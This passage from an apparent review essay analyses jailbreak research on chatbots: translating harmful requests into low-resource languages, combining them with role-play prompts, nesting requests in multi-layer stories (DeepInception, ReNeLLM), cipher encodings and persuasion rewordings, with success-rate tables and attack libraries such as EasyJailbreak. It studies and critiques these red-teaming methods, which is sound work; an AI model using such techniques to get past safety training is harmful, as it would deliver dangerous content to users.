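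The improvement was very uneven. The rate fell from 13.0% to 2.7% in Russian, but only from 23.7% to 20.3% in Japanese. Wang and colleagues tried the instruction only in Russian, Japanese, Chinese and French, and on only three safety issues. They call these issues the most challenging, but physical dangers and the "ignore the question" trick were harder in their own results. They did not try it in Bengali or Hindi, where ChatGPT performed worst. Thinking in English might also have been least reliable in those languages, since the model must first understand the question. They concede that the method is not enough to solve the problem.

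### Translation as an attack

The other two papers take the attacker's perspective. An English speaker with a harmful request can paste it into a translation service, send the result to a chatbot and translate the answer back.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) began *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* with a small trial, machine-translating 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report into 30 languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The share of ChatGPT's answers that were unsafe rose from around 11% in the languages with the most text to 55% in those with the least. For the main study, they added 300 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data and had native speakers translate all 315 into nine languages, creating the MultiJail dataset. GPT-4 classified English translations of the answers as safe,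 unsafe or invalid (off topic or incoherent).

Deng and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, someone simply asks in their own language and stumbles past the safety training. In the second, an attacker combines the translated request with an English jailbreak prompt, for which they took the top-voted role-play prompt from a sharing website. The unsafe rates were as follows:

| Language of the request | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ChatGPT, with jailbreak prompt | GPT-4, with jailbreak prompt |
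| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| Nine others, on average | 10.2% | 6.0% | 80.9% | 40.7% |
| At least one of the nine | 44.8% | 27.3% | 99.4% | 79.0% |

The paper's most striking average, 80.9%, came mostly from the role-play prompt. ChatGPT reached 72.1% in English with the prompt alone, and translating the request added about nine points. With the prompt in place, the request's language made little difference. In Wei and colleagues' terms, the result came mainly from competing objectives and partly from mismatched generalisation.

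Translating the jailbreak prompt along with the request weakened the attack. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drops in the languages with the least available text. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model could no longer follow the prompt properly.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, ran the plainest test of the three. They put the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench through Google Translate into 12 languages, added no jailbreak prompt, and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They labelled the translated answers by hand, using the three labels from Wei and colleagues. A selection of the results shows the pattern:

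| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Italian | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, counts a request as answered if GPT-4 complied in any of the last four languages. No single language came near that. If success in each language had been independent of the others, the combined rate would have been 84%, so the overlap between them was small. Which requests got through in a given language seems to have been fairly haphazard, and an attacker gains a lot by trying another language.

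The Hmong result is the most worrying, although the attack succeeded less often than in Zulu. GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, but two thirds of its replies were useless, often because it identified or translated the text instead of acting on it. A newer model with better Hmong would be easier to attack this way, unless its safety training had also improved. Even the successful answers tended to be less detailed than those from the role-play prompt in English, which Yong and colleagues attribute to GPT-4's stronger command of English.

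Yong and colleagues also ran some of the English-language attacks from Wei and colleagues for comparison. The role-play prompt worked on 56% of the requests, but Base64 worked on only 0.2%. Wei and colleagues had reported 34% for their strongest Base64 attack on GPT-4, using different requests. Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added protection against Base64 in the meantime. If so, OpenAI had addressed this well-known encoding within months of GPT-4's release but left the model vulnerable to requests in Zulu.

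Yong and colleagues identify mismatched generalisation as the failure, but they acknowledge that they show how the attack works and not why. They told OpenAI about the attack before publishing.

The three papers' findings agree more closely than their headline numbers do. Wang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues tested the same version of ChatGPT, and both found Bengali far worse than Chinese, at 37.4% against 8.1% on XSafety and 28.3% against 2.2% on MultiJail. For GPT-4 in Bengali, Deng and colleagues report 12.7% and Yong and colleagues 13.3%, although they used different requests, translators and judges. Deng and colleagues class Bengali as "low-resource", while Yong and colleagues class it as mid-resource and keep "low-resource" for languages such as Zulu and Hmong, so the two papers' "low-resource" averages are not comparable.

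#### More languages in the safety data

Deng and colleagues tried safety training in multiple languages, a fix like the one Yuan and colleagues had proposed for ciphers but not tested. They wrote 50 English examples, a mix of harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary questions, and had ChatGPT translate them into the nine other languages of MultiJail. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on these 500 pairs cut its average unsafe rate from 10.2% to 4.0%. With the jailbreak prompt, the rate fell from 80.9% to 60.0%. A larger share of safety examples made the model even safer but worse at general reasoning tests.

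That is a good result for 500 examples. But the test used the same languages as the training, so it doesn't show whether safety would spread to an eleventh language. This matters less than it did for ciphers, because there are far fewer languages than possible codes. Google's translation service covered 77 low-resource languages at the time, and a developer could train a model on all of them.

### Whose attack is it?

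XSafety counts as Hong Kong research because it is a chapter of Wang's thesis at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the city's Research Grants Council helped fund it.

The paper by Deng and colleagues came mainly from the Chinese company Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, with a Hong Kong connection through one of its four authors. Yue Deng, Wenxuan Zhang and Lidong Bing worked at DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, and Deng was also a doctoral student at Nanyang. The fourth author, Sinno Jialin Pan, listed both Nanyang and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, gave a Hong Kong e-mail address and thanked the Hong Kong Jockey Club Charities Trust for its support. The three researchers behind the GPT-4 paper were all at Brown University in the United States. A Hong Kong team was among the first to measure the weakness, but others elsewhere did so at the same time,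 so multilingual attacks should not be described as a Hong Kong invention.

*EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a library from Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, credits its multilingual attack to Deng and colleagues. The attack had an average success rate of 76% across ten models but hardly worked on Llama 2. The open-source scanner garak has a module for low-resource languages whose documentation links to the Brown paper. That paper is also the source for *Low-Resource Language Jailbreak* (2023), an entry in the vulnerability database of the testing company Promptfoo. None of the three credits XSafety for the technique, although *EasyJailbreak* credits Yuan and colleagues, from the team behind XSafety, for its cipher attacks.

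The difference lies in what each paper offers a programmer. An attack library needs a transformation that it can apply to any request, the τ in the formula for the attack success rate, and translation is one. Zhou and colleagues build their multilingual attack from only a translation step and a judge. XSafety supplies requests instead, and a library usually has its own. Many of XSafety's requests would also be awkward to use because they contain nothing for a model to refuse.

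Translation is also cheap and easy to extend to more languages. Yong and colleagues give Google's price as $0.02 per 1,000 characters, so translating a 100-character request costs a fifth of a cent. The attack doesn't need human translators. When Deng and colleagues repeated their test with machine translation, the unsafe rate was slightly higher, at 11.2% against 10.2%. Proofreading for XSafety cost only about $330 per language, but adding an eleventh language would require translating and checking another 2,800 items. By January 2024, *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2024) was describing multilingual jailbreaking as a translation-based method.

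The XSafety dataset has mostly influenced people who build defences and safety benchmarks. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), for Southeast Asian languages, and *Schützen* (2026), for Bulgarian and German, both cite it. In *Soteria* (2025), Banerjee, Layek and colleagues used it to test a method for making open models safer in 12 languages. They find the attention heads (components that move information between words) that matter most for each language. They then train a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtract the resulting changes from those heads in the original. This alters about 3% of the model's parameters. On XSafety, the rate of unsafe answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fell from 12% to 5% in English and from 13% to 8% in Bengali.

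Before any changes, this model was hardly any safer in English than in Bengali. ChatGPT's much larger gap in 2023 partly reflected how well OpenAI had trained it in English. The comparison is limited because Banerjee and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4o, and machine-translated the items into the four of their languages that XSafety lacks. They also put the XSafety results in an appendix and used the main text for MultiJail and a new dataset of their own. On MultiJail, which is the harder test, the unmodified Llama model gave unsafe answers to 43% of the English prompts.

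## November 2023: requests placed inside nested stories

Unlike ciphers and translations, the last of the three techniques leaves the request in plain English and surrounds it with fiction. In *DeepInception*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had chatbots write stories whose characters tell further stories and discuss how to do something that the chatbots would normally refuse to explain.

Four of the six authors worked in the TMLR machine-learning group at Hong Kong Baptist University. Jiangchao Yao was at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Tongliang Liu was at the University of Sydney. The team revised the paper more than once, and its main numbers changed. *DeepInception* (2024), the version for a NeurIPS workshop on safe generative AI, was 65 pages long.

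### How the method works

The library chatbot, which must not reveal how a novel ends, refuses a direct question. But a reader could instead ask for a story about a book club, in which one member makes up a tale about two sailors, and one of the sailors recounts a dream about a bookseller. Each character suggests something about the novel's last chapter, so the chatbot reveals the ending in pieces, as dialogue, while following an instruction to write fiction.

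DeepInception places the request inside nested stories using a fixed template. The attacker fills in the kind of story, the numbers of characters and layers, and the goal. The template also includes a villain for the characters to oppose, which Li and colleagues expected to lower the model's moral concern. This static attack needs only one message, with no second model and no access to the target's weights. The *DeepInception* project page offers the hypothesis that the layers get harmful information past the model's defences by scattering it among many characters.

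Li and colleagues varied the parts one at a time. More characters helped to some extent, and five layers worked better than one, but with too many layers the output sometimes drifted from the original goal. Some kinds of story worked better on one model than on another, perhaps because their pretraining text differed. Combining a fictional setting with several layers worked better than either alone. This comparison used only Falcon and Vicuna, two open models with comparatively little safety training, so it is weak evidence that nesting matters on a model like GPT-4.

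The fiction itself was not new, as people had been sharing role-play jailbreaks online since 2022. The new element was the nesting.

### What a score of 41.6% means

The latest version of the paper reports DeepInception's scores on a subset of AdvBench as 41.6% for GPT-4, 46.4% for GPT-4o and 42.8% for Llama 2. When Li and colleagues added a short safety reminder to the prompt, the scores for both GPT models fell to about 21%. These scores are not attack success rates, so 41.6% does not mean that about four in ten requests to GPT-4 succeeded.

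GPT-4 acted as the judge and gave each answer a harmfulness score from 1, for a refusal, to 5. Li and colleagues don't state how they turned the scores into percentages, but they seem to have divided the average by 5. A model that refuses everything would then score 20%, and many entries in their tables are exactly 20.0%. The other figures also fit, since they are all multiples of 0.4, the smallest step possible with 50 requests scored out of 5.

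If s is the average score, the reported figure is s/5. For GPT-4, s is 5 × 0.416 = 2.08. A scale on which refusal counts as zero would give

(s − 1)/4 = (2.08 − 1)/4 = 27%

The same average can come from very different numbers of successes, so even 27% is not a success rate. An average of 2.08 over 50 requests is a total of 104 points. GPT-4 could have reached that total with 13 fully harmful answers (5 points each), one middling answer (3 points) and 36 refusals (1 point each), or with 48 answers that scored 2 and two that scored 4. About a quarter of the requests succeeded completely in the first case and none did in the second, but the paper would report 41.6% for both.

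The floor distorts low scores the most. On the corrected scale, the reminder almost eliminated the attack's effect, reducing it from 27% to about 1%, while the uncorrected score fell only by about half, from 41.6% to 21%. Li and colleagues also describe DeepInception as still effective against Claude 3, where it scored 39.6% on the small Haiku model and 22.0% on the larger Sonnet. The Sonnet score is 2.5% when corrected, hardly more than if the model had refused every request. On a second benchmark, DeepInception scored only about 22%.

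Some entries don't fit this reading. One version of the paper gives PAIR, an adaptive attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, a harmfulness score of 18.8% on both Llama 2 and GPT-4. An average of scores from 1 to 5 can't fall below 20% of the maximum, so some answers must have counted as zero, perhaps because a run had failed.

#### The human scores

An earlier version of the paper led with human scores on a scale of 0 to 5. A refusal scored 0, so the scores needed no correction for a minimum above zero. By this measure, DeepInception scored 11.2% on GPT-4. The latest version puts the human scores in an appendix and leads with scores assigned by GPT-4. The table shows both sets, with the corrected scale between them.

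| Model | Reported, GPT-4 as judge | The same, with refusal as zero | Human scoring | Human scoring, with safety reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon | 69.6% | 62.0% | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Vicuna | 71.2% | 64.0% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Llama 2 | 42.8% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6% | 44.5% | 23.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 27.0% | 11.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 33.0% | – | – |

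The paper's main figure for GPT-4 nearly quadrupled, from 11.2% to 41.6%, because the judge and scale changed. The scale's floor accounts for about half of the rise, and the change of judge accounts for the rest. GPT-4 rated four models' answers as more harmful than people did, but rated Llama 2's as less harmful.

Li and colleagues had warned against using language models as judges. In their trials, GPT-3.5 gave the top score, 10 out of 10, to a Llama 2 reply that declined to give advice on shoplifting. They concluded that a model may be unsuitable for judging jailbreaks if jailbreaks can fool it, and they reported that GPT-4 can be fooled.

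The human scale is flawed too, because its lower levels describe minor inaccuracies and misleading information, which mixes wrong answers with dangerous ones. In one of the paper's examples, labelled as fake news, characters discuss how Donald Trump might win the 2024 election and give ordinary campaign advice, such as using social media and building a strong team. In another test, Li and colleagues nested pictures instead of stories, placing an image of a weapon inside a series of photo frames. The image-reading version of GPT-4 followed the story, but they concede that it produced nothing objectionable.

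Even so, the attack beat PAIR on all five models by human scoring, including GPT-4, where PAIR scored 4.0%. Among the attacks compared, only AutoDAN did better on any model, with 66.4% on Vicuna, and AutoDAN needs access to the model's weights. The result is respectable for a single message that anyone can paste into a chat window, though it is below four requests in ten.

### Does obedience explain it?

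Li and colleagues based their idea on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. The volunteers did not know the shocks were fake, and 65% were willing to go to a level they believed dangerous. In the analogy, the attacker is the experimenter, the model is the volunteer, and the story's text is the person receiving the shocks. The nested story supposedly leads the model gradually into a state of "self-loss", in which it follows instructions without weighing the danger.

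Authority can't explain why the model refuses the plain request but not the nested one, since the same user sends both with the same authority. Li and colleagues reply in effect that Milgram's experimenter persuaded people rather than directly commanding them. That reading is doubtful, because the experimenter told reluctant volunteers that they had no choice but to continue. The gradual increase in the shocks is a better parallel, since a story can also approach its harmful part in small steps.

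Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that tests this idea, though they present it as a further strength of the attack. After a DeepInception prompt, they sent new harmful requests directly, with no story around them. If the prompt had put the model into a general state of obedience, these requests should have succeeded too. By human scoring, none did on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-4 was less strict when judging its own answers, scoring them 27.2% after two such requests, or 9% on a scale where a refusal counts as zero. Only Falcon became more compliant than it had been inside the story.

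Follow-up questions about the story had the opposite effect. On a smaller set of requests, GPT-4's rate rose from 16.0% after the first prompt to 42.7% after three follow-up questions, and GPT-3.5's from 16.0% to 50.7%. The two tests used different requests, so the exact gap between their results means little. But the pattern suggests that on the better-trained models the effect lasts as long as the conversation stays within the story, and that the paper's title is wrong to call the models "hypnotised".

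#### The decomposition of probabilities

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical account. Let X be the direct request, X′ the story prompt around it, H′ the story that the model writes and H the harmful content. Then

p(H′, H | X′, X) = p(H | H′, X, X′) · p(H′ | X, X′)

The chance of getting both the story and the harmful content equals the chance of getting the story times the chance that the harmful content follows it. If a model starts the story 90% of the time and supplies the harmful content in half of those cases, the attack works 45% of the time. The chance that the model answers the plain request, p(H | X), may be tiny, but it doesn't affect this result.

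The equation is correct, but it is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two events and for prompts that fail as well as those that work. The argument depends on p(H | H′, X, X′) being large, and Li and colleagues support this with an analogy to Milgram. The equation therefore restates the effect, and only the analogy offers an explanation. The equation also doesn't imply that deeper nesting will help, because each further layer adds a factor of at most 1, so the product can grow only if the layers make the other factors larger.

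A better explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A story opens harmlessly, so by the time the harmful part arrives, the model has already passed the point where refusals usually begin. H′ would then work like a very long version of the agreeable opening that Wei and colleagues dictated. In the DeepInception paper, however, the dictated opening scored 0.0% on all five models, even Vicuna, which counts against this explanation because a friendly start alone was not enough there. But Wei and colleagues had found that it sometimes worked on GPT-4, and a zero on a model as compliant as Vicuna makes the comparison look unreliable.

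#### A case of competing objectives?

In an appendix, Li and colleagues give a plainer explanation. Models' training text includes accounts of crimes, and when a request turns a crime into a plot, the model continues the plot. They add that models may be unable to grasp abstract moral ideas, and so respond to the surface of the request.

The safety reminder is a good test of the second part, because a short reminder would not make a model start refusing if it could not recognise the harm inside a story. When the reminder was added, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly always started refusing. Vicuna and Falcon, which had much less safety training, changed far less. This roughly fits the competing-objectives explanation, in which the model can detect such content and has learned to refuse it, but the detailed story instructions outweigh that training unless the prompt includes a reminder.

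Mismatched generalisation remains possible, because few refusal examples can have contained stories four or five layers deep. The reminder's effect does not rule it out, since an instruction to think in English also restored many refusals in the multilingual tests, where the likely cause was a gap in training coverage. Adding layers cannot separate the two explanations, because each layer that makes the prompt stranger also gives the model more instructions to follow. A control modelled on the "Hello!" test by Wei and colleagues would help by keeping the nested form and making the writing instructions optional. On the existing evidence, competing objectives explains more than the Milgram analogy and needs no claim about a model's psychology.

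### ReNeLLM, a different kind of nesting

Researchers outside Hong Kong were also nesting requests that month. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2023) presented a method called ReNeLLM, short for rewriting and nesting. They worked at Nanjing University and at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company.

ReNeLLM first has a language model disguise the request. The program picks at random from six kinds of rewriting, such as shortening the request, changing its word order or translating part of it, and applies them in random order. A judge checks that the result keeps its harmful meaning. The program then places the rewritten request in an unfinished piece of code, table or text for the target to complete. The question about the novel's ending might become an empty cell in a table of plot summaries. If the target refuses, the program starts again with new random choices,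 up to a set limit.

So the two methods share little beyond the word "nested". ReNeLLM has one layer, and its container is usually not a story. It also needs a second model and repeated attempts, and it is more adaptive than DeepInception because it uses the target's replies to decide whether to try again. Li and colleagues contributed the story within a story, in a form that works from a single fixed message, and the psychological interpretation. They count the lack of a helper model as an advantage, which it is for a casual attacker.

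Ding and colleagues reported higher numbers, on all 520 AdvBench instructions:

| Target | One prompt | At least one of six prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 58.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Instant | 90.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude 2 | 69.6% | 97.9% |
| Llama 2, smallest model | 51.2% | 95.8% |

These are true success rates, because the GPT-4 judge classified each answer only by whether it contained harmful content. The 58.9% for GPT-4 therefore isn't directly comparable to DeepInception's 41.6%. The corrected 27% is a fairer comparison, though it is still an average of degrees of harm, whereas Ding and colleagues count harmful answers. ReNeLLM was probably the stronger attack. The Claude 2 result is also notable because that model had resisted CipherChat in ASCII.

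ReNeLLM builds on the Shenzhen work. Because CipherChat failed with unfamiliar codes, Ding and colleagues inferred that a good container for a request must be something common in the model's training data, and they started with code completion. They attribute the failure of safety training to changes in which part of a prompt the model prioritizes, an explanation close to competing objectives. If they are right about familiar containers, nesting works because the task is ordinary. DeepInception's stories belong to an ordinary genre but have a very unusual structure, and Li and colleagues found that models began to lose track of the story when the nesting grew too deep.

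### Did vendors block the prompt?

The DeepInception prompt itself should be easy to block, because its wording is fixed apart from a few blanks and Li and colleagues printed it in full. Ding and colleagues had already observed that hand-made jailbreaks tend to stop working once they spread on community websites, because vendors keep updating their models. But the *DeepInception* project page has no notice that a vendor had blocked this one.

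The later results in the paper suggest that developers did not quickly block the attack across models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, six months after the attack became public. A model trained to refuse the published prompt should have scored close to 20%, but GPT-4o scored 46.4%, slightly more than GPT-4. Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, scored nearly as much as GPT-4. Claude 3 Sonnet, released the same month, refused almost everything, but Anthropic probably would not have blocked the prompt on one model and not the other. Sonnet's greater ability or more effective safety training is a more likely reason.

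A vendor could also put the safety reminder in the system prompt, which was cheaper than retraining. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a reminder made GPT-4 and GPT-4o refuse almost every attack, although a vendor would first have to check that it did not make the models refuse harmless fiction. The EasyJailbreak team re-ran the attack in 2024, and a later test recorded a 0% success rate on GPT-5.1. OpenAI may have taught the model to recognise this particular template, or the model may now refuse harmful content in any story.

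## 2024: attack libraries and research benchmarks take in the techniques

In March 2024, Zhou and colleagues at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory released EasyJailbreak, a Python library with ready-made "recipes" for a dozen published attacks, including all three techniques (Cipher, MultiLingual and DeepInception). A user chooses a target model, a set of requests and a judge, then starts the attack with a few lines of code.

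Research benchmarks included fewer of the techniques than attack libraries did. Of four benchmarks released between February and June 2024, one included the ciphers and translations, and none included the nested stories.

### How a library takes an attack apart

Zhou and colleagues build every attack from four kinds of component. A mutator, the τ in the attack success rate formula, rewrites the prompt, and an evaluator serves as the judge J. The other two are for attacks that produce many candidate prompts. A selector picks the most promising candidates to develop further, and a constraint discards those bound to fail.

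An adaptive attack on the chatbot that must not reveal how a novel ends might generate 20 rewordings of a question about the ending, discard five that are no longer about the novel, send the other 15, and reword the best of them again. This loop runs until the evaluator finds a success or the attacker gives up.

The recipes for Cipher, MultiLingual and DeepInception contain only mutators and a judge. These attacks are static, meaning they don't loop, so there is nothing to select and little that could drift off topic. DeepInception has one mutator, which pastes the request into the story template, and MultiLingual has one that translates the request. Cipher has four, for ASCII, Caesar, Morse and SelfCipher. By contrast, the recipe for ReNeLLM, the other "nested" attack of November 2023, needs a random selector, six mutators and a constraint that drops any rewording that has lost its harmful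 meaning.

Static attacks also take little time to run. Zhou and colleagues report that attacks that search for a working prompt took 764 hours of processing time on the smaller of two Llama 2 models, while hand-written prompts took the least time of all. They warn, however, that the success rate of hand-written prompts may drop sharply when developers update their models.

In EasyJailbreak, Zhou and colleagues class Cipher and MultiLingual as "long-tail encoding", a category they explain using Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation. The third attack in the category, CodeChameleon, encrypts the request and gives the model a function to decode it. Several of the people who built EasyJailbreak had also written CodeChameleon. Zhou and colleagues put DeepInception under "human design", together with role play.

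### One test on ten models

Before EasyJailbreak, a reader who wanted to know whether ciphers worked better than translation had to compare papers with different requests and different judges. Zhou and colleagues ran 11 of their recipes on the same ten models, with requests from AdvBench, GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and settings taken from the original papers. The attack success rates were as follows:

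| Target | Cipher | MultiLingual | DeepInception | Average of 11 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 63% | 35% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80% | 100% | 66% | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61% | 2% | 8% | 31% |
| Llama 2 13B | 90% | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| Vicuna 7B | 28% | 94% | 29% | 77% |
| Vicuna 13B | 76% | 100% | 17% | 83% |
| ChatGLM3 | 78% | 100% | 33% | 77% |
| Qwen 7B | 58% | 99% | 58% | 74% |
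| InternLM 7B | 99% | 99% | 36% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 100% | 40% | 88% |
| Average | 74% | 76% | 32% | 63% |

On GPT-4, the three encoding attacks averaged 70%, while the five attacks that search for a prompt averaged 12%. A Caesar cipher worked better than the much more elaborate search programs. Part of the gap arises because some of the search attacks need a model's weights, and nobody outside OpenAI has GPT-4's.

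But this was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which predates the papers on all three techniques. A test on it can show that the attacks are reproducible, but not whether OpenAI did anything about them.

#### Why the numbers differ from the original papers

| Technique | EasyJailbreak, GPT-4 | Original paper, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cipher | 75% | 55% (Morse) to 73% (Caesar), on English crime requests |
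| MultiLingual | 63% | 6% on average over nine languages, 27% in at least one of them |
| DeepInception | 35% | 41.6% as reported, 27% with refusal as zero, 11.2% by human scoring |

The Cipher figures for GPT-4 may be a successful replication, but those for Llama 2 are a reason for caution. Yuan and colleagues had found that Llama 2 chat models could hardly use Caesar or ASCII, so rates of 61% and 90% cannot come mainly from those two codes. Zhou and colleagues attribute the rates to Llama 2's strong language abilities, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. SelfCipher is a likelier source because it involves no decoding, but Zhou and colleagues report one number for all four variants, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

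The judge may have contributed too. On 400 answers that people had labelled, GPT-4 Turbo was right 93.5% of the time and wrongly counted 7% of the harmless answers as harmful, compared with 40% for matching stock refusal phrases. That is good performance for ordinary text, but Zhou and colleagues describe no step for decoding a reply before judging it. In the CipherChat study, GPT-4 had been less reliable at judging GPT-3.5's attempts at ASCII.

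The gap is large for translation, 63% against an average of 6%, and the recipe adds no role-play prompt that could explain it. Zhou and colleagues most likely counted a request as answered if any of the languages worked. In that case 27%, rather than the 6% average, would be the figure to compare, and the different requests could explain much of the remaining gap. Yong and colleagues had used AdvBench on the same version of GPT-4 and reached 79% when they counted success in any of four languages. The average of 76% includes near-zero rates for the two Llama 2 models, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to Llama 2's poor command of other languages. Without those two models, the average is 94%.

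The original DeepInception paper averaged harm scores on a five-point scale, while EasyJailbreak's judge decides only whether the attack succeeded. Vicuna scored higher than GPT-3.5 in the original paper, but in EasyJailbreak the two Vicuna models fell to 29% and 17% and GPT-3.5 rose to 66%. Perhaps Vicuna wrote many vaguely sinister stories that earned partial credit in the original scoring but counted as failures in EasyJailbreak.

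Some of the changes in score may mean very little. ReNeLLM scored 87% on GPT-3.5 in both its own paper and EasyJailbreak, but its GPT-4 score fell from 58.9% for a single prompt in the paper to 38% in EasyJailbreak. A difference of about 20 points between a paper and another group's rerun is evidently normal in this field, so the Cipher and DeepInception figures for GPT-4 are about as close to the originals as anyone could expect.

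### SORRY-Bench adopts the ciphers and the translations

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench* to measure refusal evenly across topics and ways of asking. Earlier request sets covered fraud heavily and self-harm lightly, and every request in AdvBench was a command. The team, led from Princeton and Virginia Tech, collected ten requests for each of 44 topics, 440 in all. They then reworded each request in 20 ways, which added 8,800 requests: six writing styles such as slang or misspelling, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five translations.

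An early version of *SORRY-Bench* (2024) reports 9,000 rewordings. According to the dataset's page, SORRY-Bench (2025), that number changed because the team removed a category on impersonation, which had an ambiguous definition and which most models complied with anyway. An audit in November 2026 still used the benchmark.

The four encodings are ASCII, Caesar, Morse and Atbash, all implemented as in CipherChat. Xie and colleagues also wrapped each encoded request in CipherChat's template, with its worked examples, and decoded the replies before judging them. They left out SelfCipher, which had been among the most effective variants on GPT-4. They do not specify whether the worked examples show an assistant complying with harmful requests, as the originals did. This is a large omission, because the ASCII attack had almost stopped working on GPT-4 when the examples were safe.

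Xie and colleagues took three of their translation languages, Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, from Deng and colleagues and added Chinese and French. They used Google Translate in both directions. They did not include nested stories. The closest style is "role play", which GPT-4 wrote using a different paper as a model.

The benchmark's score is the share of requests that a model fulfils, and it needs careful reading. Some of the 440 requests ask for things that many developers allow, such as help with a lease, so GPT-4o's 30% on the plain requests is not a failure rate. The informative number is the change when the wording changes. These are the fulfilment rates for six of the eight models that Xie and colleagues tested on the rewordings, calculated from the differences they report:

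| Model | Plain | ASCII | Caesar | Morse | Atbash | Tamil | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 42% | 46% | 10% | 0% | 31% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 69% | 43% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% | 26% |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 1% | 13% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 18% | 74% |

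Seven of the eight models fulfilled almost no requests written in cipher. Mistral 7B fulfilled two thirds of the requests in plain English but none in cipher, because it could not read them. Xie and colleagues count nonsense as refusal, which is reasonable for a benchmark about refusals but makes the cipher results useless for ranking models by safety. GPT-4o was the only model that complied more often in any cipher than in plain English, and it did so in ASCII and Caesar.

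The Tamil results are more informative because the models differ in how well they know the language. Vicuna and Mistral struggle with it and comply less than in English. Gemma, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 know enough Tamil to answer, and they refuse far less often than in English. GPT-4o's compliance rates in English and the five other languages differ by at most four points. If mismatched generalisation is right, a model should become more vulnerable in a language as it learns it, then less vulnerable once safety training covers that language. The eight models fit this pattern well, though they come from different companies and nobody followed a single model through the whole sequence.

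OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, seven months after the multilingual papers. By then it seems to have closed most of the gap in the five languages tested. The tests did not include Zulu or Hmong, the languages in which GPT-4 had refused least often.

The five persuasion techniques were the strongest rewordings in the set, ahead of ciphers and translations. They add an appeal to logic or a false claim about purpose to a request, and they raised GPT-4o's fulfilment rate from 30% to between 82% and 95%. Xie and colleagues took these techniques from a different paper. They require no code, translation or unusual ability in the model.

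### Three benchmarks that left them out

The techniques were widely cited, but not every benchmark of the period included them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and included no ciphers, translation or nested stories. They list several attacks they left out and give reasons, such as the cost of running one and missing code for another. The three techniques are not on that list either, so the team may never have considered them.

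The benchmark's purpose explains part of the omission. Mazeika and colleagues were interested in automated red-teaming, in which programs generate the test prompts. But they also included hand-written jailbreak templates from the internet, and DeepInception's template would have fitted among those. Their rules for counting a success better explain the omission of the other two techniques. An answer had to be in English, or otherwise easy for an English speaker to recognise as harmful, so a reply in Bengali or Morse code would have counted as a failure unless somebody added a decoding step. Mazeika and colleagues do mention encoded replies once, as a way for a jailbroken model to help a user get past an output filter.

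The choice of attacks in a benchmark can affect which weaknesses developers fix. In the same paper, Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to refuse prompts from GCG, the attack by Zou and colleagues that adds an optimised string of characters to a request, and kept updating the prompts during training. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which had been among the most resistant. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, so a developer who trains against the methods in a benchmark may gain little protection from methods it lacks.

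*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is the oddest case. Its 5,000 attack prompts draw on 20 popular hand-written templates, three automated methods and a stock of GCG strings, but none of the three techniques. Most of the researchers were at Shanghai AI Laboratory, three also worked on EasyJailbreak, and two had posts at Hong Kong universities, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the omission.

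Their filter would have removed the ciphers anyway. They generated about 240,000 candidate prompts, sent them to every model in the study and kept the 5,000 that drew unsafe answers from the largest share of models. This rule favours attacks on weaknesses that most models share. A cipher attack works only on models able enough to read the cipher, so a Caesar cipher prompt that worked perfectly on GPT-4 but confused every other model would have scored near the bottom.

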